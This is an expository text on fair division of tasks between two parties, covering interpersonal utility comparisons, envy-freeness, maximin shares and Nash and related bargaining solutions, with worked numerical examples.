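Some comparisons need no agreed w. All three tasks would take A 10 hours, and y and z take 4 of those, or 40%. Doing x costs B 20% of its own total. These percentages stay the same whether A counts in hours or minutes, because each one divides the cost of a party's bundle by that party's cost for all three tasks. So "A bears a larger share of its own total than B does" passes the change-of-units test.

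Baccelli's general point is that the more precisely each party's numbers measure its own costs, the more we can compare between parties, even if we assume nothing about how their units relate. If we know only the order of each party's preferences, we can compare very little. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we can then match at most three positions: the bottom, the top and an undifferentiated middle. A's 4 hours and B's 20 points would both be in the middle.

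But we may want to compare burdens instead of shares. If w is 0.25, all three tasks would cost B the equivalent of 25 hours, so B's 20% would be 5 hours, a heavier burden than A's 4 hours even though B's share is smaller.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) think that economists gave up on comparing burdens too soon. Real data on what consumers buy contain more information than textbook models use, enough in principle to compare differences in utility between people scientifically. The 19th-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. If the smallest difference A notices is half an hour and the smallest B notices is 5 points, then w is 0.1. This method has the drawback of giving more weight to people who notice finer differences.

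In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for a unit outside the parties' minds. Suppose the planner can also give A and B days off, always the same number to both. If a day off makes up for 5 hours of tasks for A and 50 points for B, whatever tasks they already have, we can measure both parties' costs in days off, and w is 0.1.

In general, let φₜ(x) be the outcome x with t units of something added. That something can be a physical good, but it can also be any consistent way of changing outcomes, such as increasing everyone's consumption by a percentage. It is a common unit if, for every person and every outcome,

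u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t.

Adding t units must raise everybody's utility by exactly t. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities comparable if at least one such unit exists.

They also give a way to check this without finding the unit. Under a mild regularity condition, the utilities are comparable exactly when, at every outcome, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. A person's gradient lists how fast their utility rises as each feature of the outcome increases. Such a change exists exactly when no weighted sum of the people's gradients is zero, where the weights must add up to 1 but may be negative.

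This condition fails for two people with identical tastes if one scores every outcome as s and the other as s². When the first score rises from 1 to 2, the second rises by 3, from 1 to 4. When the first rises from 2 to 3, the second rises by 5, from 4 to 9. No unit can therefore add 1 to both scores every time.

It also fails if there is an outcome from which no change would benefit everyone. When the chores are fixed, any Pareto-optimal assignment is such an outcome, because one party can gain only if another loses. (The theory assumes outcomes that vary continuously, so it does not strictly apply to our eight assignments, but they have the same problem.) The common unit therefore has to be something besides the tasks, such as days off or better equipment.

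A subtler failure involves three households that each buy two goods. Caradonna and Raines measure each household's welfare as the amount of money it would need, at a fixed set of prices, to live as well as it does now. The three figures look comparable because all are in money at the same prices. But at one outcome, any small change in what a household consumes gives three gains, g₁, g₂ and g₃, for which 6g₁ − 9g₂ + 4g₃ = 0. If all three gains equalled g, the left side would equal g, so no small change can raise all three figures by the same amount.

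The choice of measure can affect policy. For these households, Caradonna and Raines compare two taxes that raise the same revenue, one on each good. Adding up the money figures favours taxing the second good, while adding up their logarithms, which do have a common unit, favours taxing the first.

There may be more than one common unit. Suppose a better set of tools compensates A for 2 hours and B for 4 points. Using tools as the unit gives a w of 0.5, and the total-cost rule assigns all three tasks to A, whereas with days off it assigned A only y and z. Caradonna and Raines accept that the planner needs further economic or moral reasons to choose between units. They do not claim that a common unit measures what people feel. If B were a thousand times more sensitive than A to both tasks and days off, days off would still give a w of 0.1, so Jevons's problem remains.

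### When a rough exchange rate is enough

None of these methods gives a precise w that everyone has to accept. We may not need one with Sen's method, which tries every exchange rate that the evidence allows. In his later example, most people would accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, and they can be sure of this without knowing how Nero's feelings compare, unit for unit, with anyone else's.

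Here are the five Pareto-optimal assignments, with both parties' costs in A's hours.

| A does | A's cost | B's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 100w | 100w |
| z | 1 | 70w | 1 + 70w |
| y | 3 | 50w | 3 + 50w |
| y, z | 4 | 20w | 4 + 20w |
| x, y, z | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The total-cost rule gives y and z to A if an hour is worth between 3⅓ and 16⅔ points, that is, if w is between 0.06 and 0.3. The largest-burden rule does the same if an hour is worth between 2 and 12½ points, or w is between 0.08 and 0.5. If w is below 0.08, A's 4 hours are the larger burden, and moving z back to B reduces the largest burden because B's 50w is then less than 4. If w is above 0.5, B's 20w is more than the 10 hours A would need to do everything, so the rule gives everything to A.

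Both rules give the same assignment for every w from 0.08 to 0.3. Someone who thinks w is about 0.15, but could be wrong by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, can still be sure of the assignment.

With weaker evidence, we may be able to narrow the options without settling on one. Suppose we know only that w is between 0.05 and 0.5. Under the total-cost rule, giving A only z is always better than giving it nothing, and giving it y and z is always better than giving it only y. This leaves three candidates, in which A does only z, y and z, or everything. We cannot rank these without narrowing the range, but we can work out how far each could be from the best. If A does y and z, the total is never more than 4 hours above the lowest available. It can be 5.5 hours above if A does everything, and 26 hours above if A does only z.

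Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, starts from two options and works out the smallest amount of comparison needed to rank them. To assign y under the total-cost rule, we only need to know whether 50 points burden B more than 3 hours burden A. For x, we need to know whether 6 hours burden A more than 20 points burden B. If both are true, A does y and B does x. A must also do z, because if 50 points outweigh 3 hours, 30 points must outweigh 1 hour.

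The range is wide in this example because A and B find different tasks hard. Under the total-cost rule, tasks switch from one party to the other at widely spaced values of w (about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.3). With 100 tasks these values would probably lie much closer together, and a rough estimate of w would leave some tasks undecided. But only tasks that switch within the uncertain range would be undecided, and the closer a task's switching value is to the true w, the less it matters who does it.

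### Questions to ask of a proposed comparison

Before arguing about the right exchange rate, we should check whether the assignment would change within the plausible range. We apply the rule at the lowest and highest rates that anyone could reasonably defend. If the same assignment wins at both, nobody has to settle on a single rate, because with two parties it also wins at every rate in between under either rule.

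If the assignment does change, we can ask whether there is a shared quantity that someone can measure, such as hours, distance, energy, days off or money, though money has its own difficulties. We also need a reason to think that equal amounts are equal burdens, which is often untrue of hours. For a firm or a robot, we need to know who bears the burden, and compare that person's burden.

It also matters who sets w. A gains from a low w, because it makes B's costs look small, and B gains from a high one, so neither should set it alone. Outside judges have no such stake, but if they discuss the question first, they may converge on whatever rate the first speaker suggests, so it is better to ask them separately and use the whole range of their answers. We can ask A and B too, as long as we remember which way each is likely to lean. If A argues for 0.1 and B for 0.25, both rules still give y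 and z to A and x to B, so they can divide the tasks without agreeing on w.

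## Rules in which each party judges only by its own costs

A and B can avoid arguing about an exchange rate if each judges an assignment only by its own costs. Each then has to say only whether it has a complaint by its own figures. Three guarantees that rely only on such judgments matter most for tasks.

Under the fair-share guarantee, known as proportionality, each of n parties bears at most 1/n of what all the tasks together would cost it. All three tasks would cost A 10 hours and B 100 points, so A may bear at most 5 hours and B at most 50 points.

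An assignment is envy-free if no party, judging by its own costs, would rather have another party's bundle. With two parties and additive costs, this is the same as the fair-share guarantee, because a party prefers the other bundle exactly when its own is more than half of its total cost. With three or more parties, envy-freeness is stricter. Suppose the three bundles would take a party 4, 2 and 6 hours, and it gets the 4-hour one. It bears exactly a third of its total but would rather have the 2-hour bundle.

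For the maximin share (MMS), a party imagines splitting the tasks into n bundles, knowing that it will get the one it likes least. It splits them as evenly as it can, and the cost of its worst bundle is its maximin share:

MMSᵢ = min over all splits (P₁, …, Pₙ) of max(cᵢ(P₁), …, cᵢ(Pₙ)).

The name "maximin share" comes from dividing things people want, where the party makes its smallest bundle as large as possible. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Hsu, 2025) relates the idea to Rawls's argument that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. A does best to put x in one bundle and y and z in the other, so its maximin share is 6 hours. B can split its points evenly, with y in one bundle and x and z in the other, so its maximin share is 50 points. The maximin share is never below the fair share, because the worst bundle costs at least as much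 as the average one.

All three guarantees pass the change-of-units test because each compares one cost of a party with another cost of the same party. If B marks its tasks out of 10 instead of 100, both sides of the comparison shrink by the same factor. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*, contrast this with equitability, which requires all parties to bear the same cost, so rescaling one party's numbers can make an equitable division inequitable.

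Only two of the eight assignments meet any of these guarantees, and both meet all three. In one, A does only y, at a cost of 3 hours, and B does the rest, at a cost of 50 points. In the other, A does y and z, at a cost of 4 hours, and B does the rest, at a cost of 20 points. Moving z from B to A adds an hour to A's cost and takes 30 points off B's, which many people would think a good trade. But neither party envies the other in either assignment, so envy-freeness gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

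Two parties can reach one of these assignments by divide-and-choose, where one party splits the tasks into two bundles and the other picks which bundle to do. If A splits, it separates x from y and z, B picks x, and A does y and z. If B splits, it separates y from x and z, A picks y, and B does x and z. So the outcome depends on who splits, and both parties would rather pick.

### When tasks cannot be split

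Suppose A and B have only one task to share. Whoever gets it envies the other, who has nothing to do. Sun, Chen and Doan (2021) use this example in *Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores* to show that an envy-free assignment may not exist. Allowing a party to bear up to ten times the cost of the other's bundle doesn't help, because that bundle costs 0. It can also be hard to find out whether an envy-free assignment exists. Even for two parties with identical costs, this means finding out whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every long list.

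The usual remedy is to allow a small amount of envy. An assignment is envy-free up to one task if any party that envies another would stop envying it after dropping one task from its own bundle. With one task and two parties, the party that has the task would have nothing to envy after dropping it.

Four of the eight assignments in our example are envy-free up to one task: the two envy-free ones, the one where A does only z, and the one where A does x and z. When A does only z, B bears 70 points and would prefer A's 30-point bundle, but after dropping y, B would bear only 20. When A does x and z, A bears 7 hours and B bears 50 points. If A traded x for y, they would bear only 4 hours and 20 points. So an assignment can be envy-free up to one task even though both parties would prefer another.

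The simplest way to get such an assignment is round-robin, in which the parties take turns and each picks the remaining task that costs it least. If A goes first, it picks z, B picks x, and A is left with y. If B goes first, it picks x, A picks z, and B is left with y. B then envies A, but would not if it dropped y.

With additive costs, dropping the last task a party picked always removes its envy. If party A picks before party B, A's first task costs it no more than B's first would, because A could have taken B's task instead, and likewise for their second tasks and so on. If B picks before A, the same holds for A's first task and B's second, A's second and B's third, and so on, because those tasks of B's were still available when A chose. In both cases, every task of A's except the last is paired with a different task of B's that A finds at least as bad. The argument works for any number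 of parties and uses only each party's own ranking of single tasks.

Round-robin doesn't guarantee efficiency, and for years researchers did not know whether there was always an assignment that was both Pareto-optimal and envy-free up to one task. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) proves that there is, for any number of parties with additive costs. The proof combines a fixed-point argument with a step-by-step algorithm. Even if tasks could be split, no other division would help one party without hurting another. The result also covers parties with unequal entitlements, so a part-time worker could have a smaller share. For a fixed number of parties, a computer can find such an assignment in time that grows polynomially with the number of tasks.

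How much "up to one task" weakens a guarantee depends on how large the tasks are. We can relax the fair-share guarantee in the same way, by requiring only that each party be within its fair share after dropping one task. All eight assignments in our example then qualify, even the one where A does everything, because A would bear only 4 of its 10 hours without x. With a hundred tasks of similar size, dropping one loosens the guarantee by about one hundredth of the total cost.

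### Dropping the lightest task

A stricter version, "up to any task", requires that envy disappear whichever task the envious party drops, even the one it minds least. In our example, only the two envy-free assignments meet this standard. When A does only z, for instance, B would still envy A after dropping x, because B's remaining work would cost it 50 points and A's would cost it 30.

Such an assignment always exists when there are two parties or at most twice as many tasks as parties. Whether it always exists in general was a major open problem until *EFX for Additive Chores* (He and Tao, 2026) showed that, for any number of parties from four up, it sometimes doesn't exist. "EFX" is the literature's name for the "up to any" standard. The paper's example for four parties has 13 tasks. Three are heavy, and we can think of the light ones as indoor and outdoor work.

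| Tasks | Cost to parties 1 and 2 | Cost to parties 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heavy tasks | 20 each | 20 each |
| 5 indoor tasks | 1 each | 7 each |
| 5 outdoor tasks | 7 each | 1 each |

He and Tao first show that no party can hold two heavy tasks, so one party holds none and the others hold one each. Suppose party 1 holds none. Every party must then put the cost of party 1's bundle at 20 or more. Otherwise some party could hold only its heavy task, the other two parties with heavy tasks could each add at most one light task, and party 1 would be left with at least eight light tasks, which is too many.

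To cost everyone at least 20, party 1's bundle must contain at least three indoor and three outdoor tasks. After dropping an indoor task, party 1 still has a cost of at least 23. But at most two outdoor tasks are left for the other three parties, so one of them has none. That party's bundle costs party 1 at most 22, the cost of a heavy task and two indoor ones, so party 1 still envies that party.

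He and Tao also show that with four or more parties, there are cases where some assignments meet the "up to any task" standard but none of them is Pareto-optimal. Christoforidis (2026), in *A Note on EFX Inapproximability for Chores*, reports that it is still open whether an assignment meeting the standard always exists for three parties with additive costs. *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores* (2026) studies the smallest unsettled cases. A counterexample with seven tasks would be a table of costs under which all 3⁷ = 2,187 assignments fail. Christoforidis also reports that a weaker guarantee can always be met with additive costs. Under it, after dropping any one of its tasks, each party bears at most twice what any other party's bundle would cost it.

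### How close everyone can get to the maximin share

Two parties can always stay within their maximin shares by using divide-and-choose. Hsu proves that larger groups can also do so whenever there are at most five more tasks than parties, as with three parties and eight tasks. With three parties and nine tasks, this is sometimes impossible.

When no division keeps everyone within their maximin share, we can look for the smallest factor by which someone must exceed it. Researchers have lowered the factor they can guarantee from 2 to 4/3, then 11/9 and finally 13/11, or about 1.18 (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026, *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*). The last figure comes from Huang and Segal-Halevi (2023), *A Reduction from Chores Allocation to Job Scheduling*.

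Their method gives each party a limit and fills bundles up to it. It first replaces the tasks with slots, ranked from heaviest to lightest. Each party's cost for the heaviest slot is the cost of its costliest task, its cost for the next slot is that of its second costliest task, and so on. In our example, the heaviest slot costs A 6 hours and B 50 points, the middle one 3 hours and 30 points, and the lightest 1 hour and 20 points. We can set the limits at the maximin shares, 6 hours for A and 50 points for B.

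We then fill a bundle from the heaviest slot down, adding a slot whenever the bundle would stay within the limit of some party still waiting for one. The first bundle is the heaviest slot alone, because adding either of the others would exceed both parties' limits. If A takes it, B takes the other two slots, which cost B exactly 50 points. To turn the slots back into tasks, we go from the lightest slot up, and each slot's owner picks the remaining task that costs it least. B picks x and then z, and A gets y. If B had taken the heaviest slot, A would have picked z and then y, leaving x to B. These are the two envy-free assignments.

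If some slots are left over, we raise the limit of the last party to receive a bundle and try again. A theorem about scheduling jobs on identical machines guarantees that no party's limit has to go above 13/11 of its maximin share.

Ezra and Garbuz prove, using four parties and eleven tasks, that no method can guarantee a factor below 31/30 for every group. The earlier bound was 44/43. The best factor that can be guaranteed for every group is between 1.03 and 1.18.

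Lin, Liu and colleagues proved in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* (November 2026) that the best factor tends to 1 as the number of parties, n, grows. But their bound on the excess over 1 shrinks only as the 24th root of log log n / log n. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ parties, that root is about 0.86, and the bound multiplies it by a constant they don't specify. For groups of a realistic size, 13/11 is still the figure to rely on.

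### Asking only which bundle is worse

So far, the parties have put a number on every task. Lin and colleagues (September 2026) study how much a planner can do by asking each party only which of two bundles is worse. These comparisons are enough to check whether an assignment is envy-free. They are also enough to identify a party's maximin share, because the party can pick out the worst bundle in every possible split and then the least bad of these. The parties' rankings of all the bundles therefore determine which assignments keep everyone within their maximin shares.

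With three or more parties, the fair-share guarantee needs numerical costs, not just each party's ranking of the bundles. Suppose three parties share two tasks, which cost one party 5 and 1 and another party 5 and 4. These two parties rank every bundle the same way. But the lighter task is within the first party's fair share, a third of its total cost (1 against 2), and above the second's (4 against 3).

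Lin and colleagues nevertheless found a rule that guarantees each party its fair share up to one task without learning what that share is. In each round, the planner splits the unassigned tasks into n piles of nearly equal size and adds one pile to each party's current bundle. Each party then points to the combined bundle it finds least bad. Following the pointers from party to party eventually leads back to a party already visited, so some of the parties form a cycle. (A party that points to its own combined bundle is a cycle by itself.) The parties in the cycle take the bundles they point to, and the others go back to the bundles they had before the round.

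In our example, the planner might start with x and y in A's pile and z in B's. Both parties choose z, so B takes it, and x and y go back to the planner. Next, the planner offers x to A and adds y to B's pile. A would rather do y and z than x, and B would rather do x, so they trade, leaving A with y and z and B with x. Each party has answered twice.

A party takes one of the n combined bundles only if no other would cost it less. Together the bundles contain all the tasks, so the one it takes costs it no more than the average of the n, which is its fair share. When fewer than n tasks are left, the planner gives them out, at most one to each party.

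The number of questions grows logarithmically with the number of tasks. Lin and colleagues prove a bound that works out to at most 192 answers in total for three parties with 1,000 tasks, and at most 420 with a million. Some of these questions are hard, though, since with 1,000 tasks the first ones require comparing piles of more than 300.

Lin and colleagues get within any chosen margin of 13/11 of the maximin share by first merging the tasks into blocks. The planner lines up the tasks in any order and uses each party's answers to cut the line, so that each block is either a single task or costs every party only a small part of its maximin share. The number of blocks depends on the number of parties and the margin, but not on the number of tasks. The planner then runs Huang and Segal-Halevi's method on the blocks, using bundles instead of numbers as limits, so A's first limit in our example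 would be "no worse than x". For a fixed number of parties and a fixed margin, the number of questions again grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks.

This shows that the planner needs very little information about each extra task, but the method is impractical. For three parties and a margin of 0.1, there could be 429 blocks, and each party would have to rank all of the about 10¹²⁹ possible bundles of them.

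Lin and colleagues also ask how much a planner loses by seeing only the parties' rankings and never their numerical costs, even with unlimited questions. When some assignment keeps everyone within their maximin shares, the planner loses nothing, because the rankings are enough to find it. When none does, the rankings don't show how far each party exceeds their share, so the planner may choose an assignment that is worse than necessary. They prove that, in the worst case, this multiplies the factor by at least 31/30 and at most 13/11.

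### When one party bears most of the hardship

The main objection to these rules is that they ignore how much the parties suffer compared with one another. Bhaskar, Sethia and colleagues (*Best of Both Worlds Guarantees for Equitable Allocations*, 2025) point out that an envy-free division can give one party a great deal and another almost nothing. In their example, n people share n items. One person values the first item at 1 and the rest at nothing, while everybody else values every item at 1/n. If that person gets the first item and the others get one each, nobody envies anybody, but with ten people, that person's share is worth 1 to them and each of the others' shares is worth only 0.1 to its owner.

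An envy-free assignment of tasks can take much more total time than another assignment would. Suppose two workers have to carry two identical boxes upstairs. Carrying a box takes one worker 5 minutes and the other, who has a bad back, an hour. The only envy-free assignment is one box each, so the injured worker works for 60 minutes and the healthy one for 5. The total-cost rule and the largest-burden rule would both give the two boxes to the healthy worker, who would finish in 10 minutes.

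Defenders of envy-freeness can reply that this objection relies on comparing one person's burden with another's. We can do this in the box example because we know how long each worker takes and have good reason to think that an hour of work is harder on the injured worker. But A's costs are in hours and B's are in points, so nobody can show that one of them bears most of the hardship without fixing an exchange rate. Envy-freeness does guarantee that neither would gain by swapping bundles, and they can check this for themselves.

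The reply works only when we can't compare the parties' costs. If B minds every task a thousand times as much as A does, an envy-free assignment may be very hard on B, whether or not anyone can prove it. Envy-freeness then guards against one kind of complaint, and a planner who knows more about the costs should use that knowledge.

We can keep only the envy-free assignments and then choose among them with a rough comparison of the parties' costs. In our example, under the total-cost rule, A should do y and z rather than only y if 30 of B's points are a heavier burden than one of A's hours. Under the largest-burden rule, A should do both if 50 of B's points are heavier than 4 of A's hours. But checking for envy first would rule out giving both boxes to the healthy worker, so we should start with the comparison where we can trust it.

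## Measuring gains from an agreed benchmark

Two assignments are envy-free, one in which A does only y and one in which A does both y and z. Choosing between them seems to need an exchange rate between hours and points, which A and B may be unable to give. Minimising the product of their costs needs no exchange rate, but it gives one party all the work.

The mathematician John Nash found a product without this fault. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied two people who can both gain by cooperating, and measured each person's gain from what happens if they don't cooperate. This starting point is the benchmark. With tasks, a party's gain is its saving, which is its cost at the benchmark minus its cost under the assignment. Nash's solution maximises the product of the savings,

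(d₁ − c₁) × (d₂ − c₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the parties' costs at the benchmark. We consider only assignments that leave neither party worse off than the benchmark, since two negative savings would also have a positive product.

Suppose A and B both need all three tasks done, and each must do them all alone if they fail to agree. The benchmark is then 10 hours for A and 100 points for B. The table gives the savings for the five Pareto-optimal assignments. Its last two columns show what happens if A can get help that cuts its benchmark to 5 hours.

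| A does | A saves (hours) | B saves (points) | Product | A saves, with help | Product, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| z | 9 | 30 | 270 | 4 | 120 |
| y | 7 | 50 | 350 | 2 | 100 |
| y, z | 6 | 80 | 480 | 1 | 80 |
| x, y, z | 0 | 100 | 0 | −5 | ruled out |

Without help, the largest product is 480, so A does y and z and B does x. If A reports in minutes, its saving becomes 600 − 240 = 360 and the product becomes 28,800, but every other product also grows by a factor of 60. In general, if A's cost c becomes kc + s, its benchmark cost d becomes kd + s, and its saving becomes (kd + s) − (kc + s) = k(d − c). The constant s cancels and k multiplies every product equally, so the same assignment still has the largest product.

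Nash's solution avoids the conclusion of Sen's theorem by giving up independence, because its ranking of two assignments also depends on the costs at the benchmark. With this third cost, we can compare the sizes of a party's savings in any unit. A saves 6 hours by doing y and z and 9 by doing only z, and the first saving is two thirds of the second whatever the unit. Shilov and colleagues report that if the ranking may use the benchmark costs but may not compare costs between parties, the only possible rule is the product of savings, possibly with different weights for different parties.

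Hall and colleagues show the difference this makes with two identical electric cars that share one unit of charging capacity. Every rule they test gives each car half. When they triple the first car's cost function, the equilibrium with equal prices gives that car 0.659 of the capacity, and the largest-burden rule gives it 0.818, the most it can get in any equilibrium. Nash's solution still gives it half. This is what we want if the factor of three comes from an arbitrary choice of units, but it also means that the first car gets no extra capacity if its driver really has a much more urgent trip.

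### Nash's conditions

Nash did not start from the product. He asked what two highly rational people would agree on if they bargained equally well and knew each other's preferences. He assumed that the answer meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: they do not settle for an outcome if another is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the possible savings look the same when we swap the two people, both save the same amount.
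- Independence: if we remove options that they would not have chosen, they still choose the same outcome.
- Freedom from units: the choice does not depend on the unit or starting point of either person's scale.

We can use the example to follow the proof that only the product meets these conditions. We choose units in which A and B each save 1 under the winning assignment, so A's unit is 6 hours and B's is 80 points. In these units, the total savings for the five assignments are 1.67, 1.88, 1.79, 2 and 1.25, so none is above 2. Suppose A and B could choose any pair of savings that adds up to 2 or less. They are in the same position in this larger problem, so by symmetry and efficiency they would each save 1. That option is also available in the real problem, so by independence they choose it there.

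Nash also let people draw lots, so a mixture of two outcomes counts as an outcome. This guarantees that no total can be above 2 once we rescale each of the winning savings to 1. Without lots, the product still picks an assignment, but the proof may not apply. When A can get help, for example, the best single assignment has a product of 120. If A does z for certain and y with a probability of 11/30, the expected savings are 2.9 hours and 48⅓ points, with a product of about 140. If the tasks recur daily, A could do y on 11 days out of 30.

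### Choosing the benchmark

When A can get outside help, Nash's solution gives it only z, so A works 1 hour instead of 4, even though nobody's costs for the tasks have changed. The switch happens when A's fallback drops below 5.8 hours, which gives A a reason to look for outside help or to pretend to have found some.

A bad fallback has the opposite effect. Suppose A's fallback is 10 hours again, but without an agreement B would have to redo some of the work and bear 200 points. The product of the two parties' gains is then 1,080 if A does y and z, and 1,170 if A does only z. B ends up with 70 points of work instead of 20 because it has more to lose if they don't agree. This is a plausible prediction of how two hard bargainers would settle, but it is hard to defend as a standard of fairness unless the parties deserve their fallbacks.

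We could instead measure savings from the current arrangement. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter their belongings without money, and the benchmark is that each keeps what he has. Their trade gains Bill 12 on his scale and Jack 5 on his, but we can't conclude that Bill did better, because their scales can't be compared. This benchmark ensures that nobody loses by the change, but it also preserves any unfairness in the starting point. If A already does all three tasks, any change would be worse for B, so A keeps doing them.

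A third possible benchmark is a coin toss that decides who does everything. Its expected cost is 5 hours for A and 50 points for B, so an assignment that leaves neither party worse off than the benchmark gives neither more than its fair share. If A does y and z, A saves 1 hour and B saves 30 points, and no other assignment saves both parties anything. Unlike the other two benchmarks, the coin toss does not depend on outside help or on who has done the work so far, so it is the easiest to defend when the parties have equal obligations.

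Shilov and colleagues work through two cases in which engineers have to choose a benchmark, the first of which is farmers sharing irrigation water. Farms differ in crops, soil and rainfall, so the planner cannot compare how much each farmer gains from the water. The farmers also own different water rights, so the planner should not treat them alike. Let cᵢ be farmer i's water rights, xᵢ the water farmer i gets, and qᵢ the unknown benefit per unit of water. With "no water" as the benchmark, the planner maximises the product over all farmers of (qᵢxᵢ)^cᵢ.

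The unknown q's only multiply the product by a constant, so they don't affect which allocation is best. Moving a little water from farmer j to farmer i raises the product whenever cᵢ/xᵢ is larger than cⱼ/xⱼ. These ratios are therefore equal at the best allocation, and everyone gets water in proportion to their rights. If three farmers hold 1, 2 and 3 shares, they get 100, 200 and 300 out of 600 units.

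Many places already allocate water this way, so the calculation gives a reason for an existing practice, but that reason depends on two choices. First, the benchmark leaves out what farmers have already spent on the season. Shilov and colleagues argue that farmers may not disclose this spending and that only water rights should count. Second, the model assumes that each extra unit of water is worth the same to a farmer as the last, so it would not fit a crop that dies below a minimum amount.

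In the second case, 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters share the last stretch of road, where a controller assigns each of them to a fast link or a slow one. Under the total-cost rule it doesn't matter who gets the fast link, because a minute saved counts the same for everyone. If the controller also compares total travel times, the long-distance commuters should get the fast link more often, to make up for the extra distance.

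But long-distance commuters may have accepted a longer trip in return for a larger home, in which case their delays may not be comparable with other people's. Shilov and colleagues use Nash's solution for this case, with uncontrolled traffic as the benchmark because it continues if nobody agrees to a new policy. The extra distance is part of the benchmark, so long-distance commuters get no compensation for it, and every commuter takes the fast link half the time. Anyone who thinks long-distance commuters live far away because they can't afford to live closer would reject this benchmark.

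### Equal shares of the best possible saving

Nash's independence condition is the most disputed of the four. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a monotonicity condition. If new options let one party save more at every level of the other's saving, and the most the other could save stays the same, the first party should not end up worse off.

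Their solution finds the most that each party could save without making the other worse off than the benchmark, then gives both parties the same fraction of that maximum. When each party's fallback is to do everything, the maxima are 10 hours and 100 points. If the parties draw lots, A always does z and does y three times out of four, and both save 67.5% of their maximum. If they need a single assignment, the natural version of the solution makes the smaller of the two fractions as large as possible. A again does y and z, and the fractions are 60% and 80%.

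Each fraction is a party's saving divided by its own maximum, so it doesn't depend on units. But the rule can still give a different result from Nash's solution. When A can get help, the maxima are 5 hours and 80 points. Doing only y gives fractions of 40% and 62.5%, and doing only z gives 80% and 37.5%, so A does y under this rule but z under Nash's solution.

Now suppose A can't do both y and z, perhaps because they happen at the same time. B's maximum falls to 50 points, the fractions for doing only z become 80% and 60%, and A does z instead of y. Removing an option that nobody had chosen has changed the result. Critics see this as arbitrary. Supporters reply that B's best possible outcome is now worse, so B gives up less by compromising.

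Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, instead compared the savings directly. The simplest of his rules, the egalitarian solution, increases both parties' savings equally from the benchmark until no more is possible. Other versions keep the savings in a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 1. These rules need an exchange rate between A's hours and B's points. If an hour is worth 10 points and A does y and z, A saves 6 hours and B saves the equivalent of 8, so the smaller saving is 6. If A does only y, they save 7 and 5, so the smaller saving is 5. A therefore does both tasks. At 6 points an hour, they save 6 and 13⅓ if A does both tasks, and 7 and 8⅓ if A does only y, so A does only y.

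Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a divide in bargaining theory over what utility numbers mean. Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treat them as scales with arbitrary units, while the egalitarian and total-cost rules treat them as real quantities, such as how much someone would pay. People do not always take the first view, since bargainers in laboratory experiments often settle on equal amounts of money.

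The egalitarian solution requires an exchange rate between the parties' costs, but it guarantees that new options never make anyone worse off, because both parties' savings can only rise together. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the solution to larger groups in which some members could also cooperate without the rest.

### What rankings alone can settle

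Nash's solution still requires each party to measure how large its own savings are. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley showed that no reasonable rule for two parties can rely only on the order of their preferences. Safra and Samet give a short version of the proof in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*.

Let a and b be the parties' savings as fractions of their maximum, and suppose the efficient outcomes are those where a + b = 1. If only each party's ranking of outcomes matters, we may replace a with a² and b with 2b − b², since neither change alters a ranking. An efficient outcome (a, 1 − a) then becomes (a², 1 − a²), which is also efficient. The problem is the same as before, so the rule must give the same answer. But these changes move the equal split (½, ½) to (¼, ¾), and they move every other efficient compromise too.

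Only four points stay where they are: neither party saves anything, A takes the whole saving, B takes the whole saving, or both do, which is impossible. A rule based only on the set of possible savings, and only on their order, must therefore be wasteful, one-sided or unworkable.

Shapley found a rule that works for three parties. Suppose that they can share a total saving of 1, starting from 0 each. We first find amounts such that if any two parties took theirs, the third would be left with 0. This gives ½ each, which exceeds the total. We then find amounts that would leave the third party with ½, which gives ¼ each. Repeating the step with each new amount gives 3/8, then 5/16, and the sequence approaches ⅓ each. Each step uses only what is left for one party after the others have taken their amounts, so stretching any party's scale does not change which division the steps lead to.

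With two parties, the same procedure alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Safra and Samet extended Shapley's rule to four or more parties, where a step can have several answers. Below the efficient outcomes, they take the smallest amount each party gets in any of these answers, and above them the largest. So ordinal rules exist for larger groups, but it would be hard to explain to a party why the limit of this sequence is its fair share.

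### Exchange rates that come from the problem itself

Shapley also proposed a way to get an exchange rate without asking what anyone feels. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley 1967, printed in 1969), an outcome is acceptable only if there are units in which it is both efficient (the total gain is as high as possible) and equitable (the gain is shared fairly). For two parties, equitable means that both gain the same amount.

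We have already found such units for A and B. If 6 hours are worth 80 points and A does y and z, the parties save equal amounts and their total saving is the highest available. Nash's solution is therefore the one we would choose if an hour were worth 13⅓ points. When A can get help and the parties may draw lots, the implied rate is 16⅔ points an hour.

The implied rate suggests that Nash's solution does compare the parties' utilities, but that the benchmark and the available options determine the comparison. Some textbooks say the solution "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities", but *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, questions this. The rate changed when A found help, which had no effect on how unpleasant any task is. So we shouldn't use the rate as evidence that 4 hours are a lighter burden than 80 points,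 or apply it to another set of tasks.

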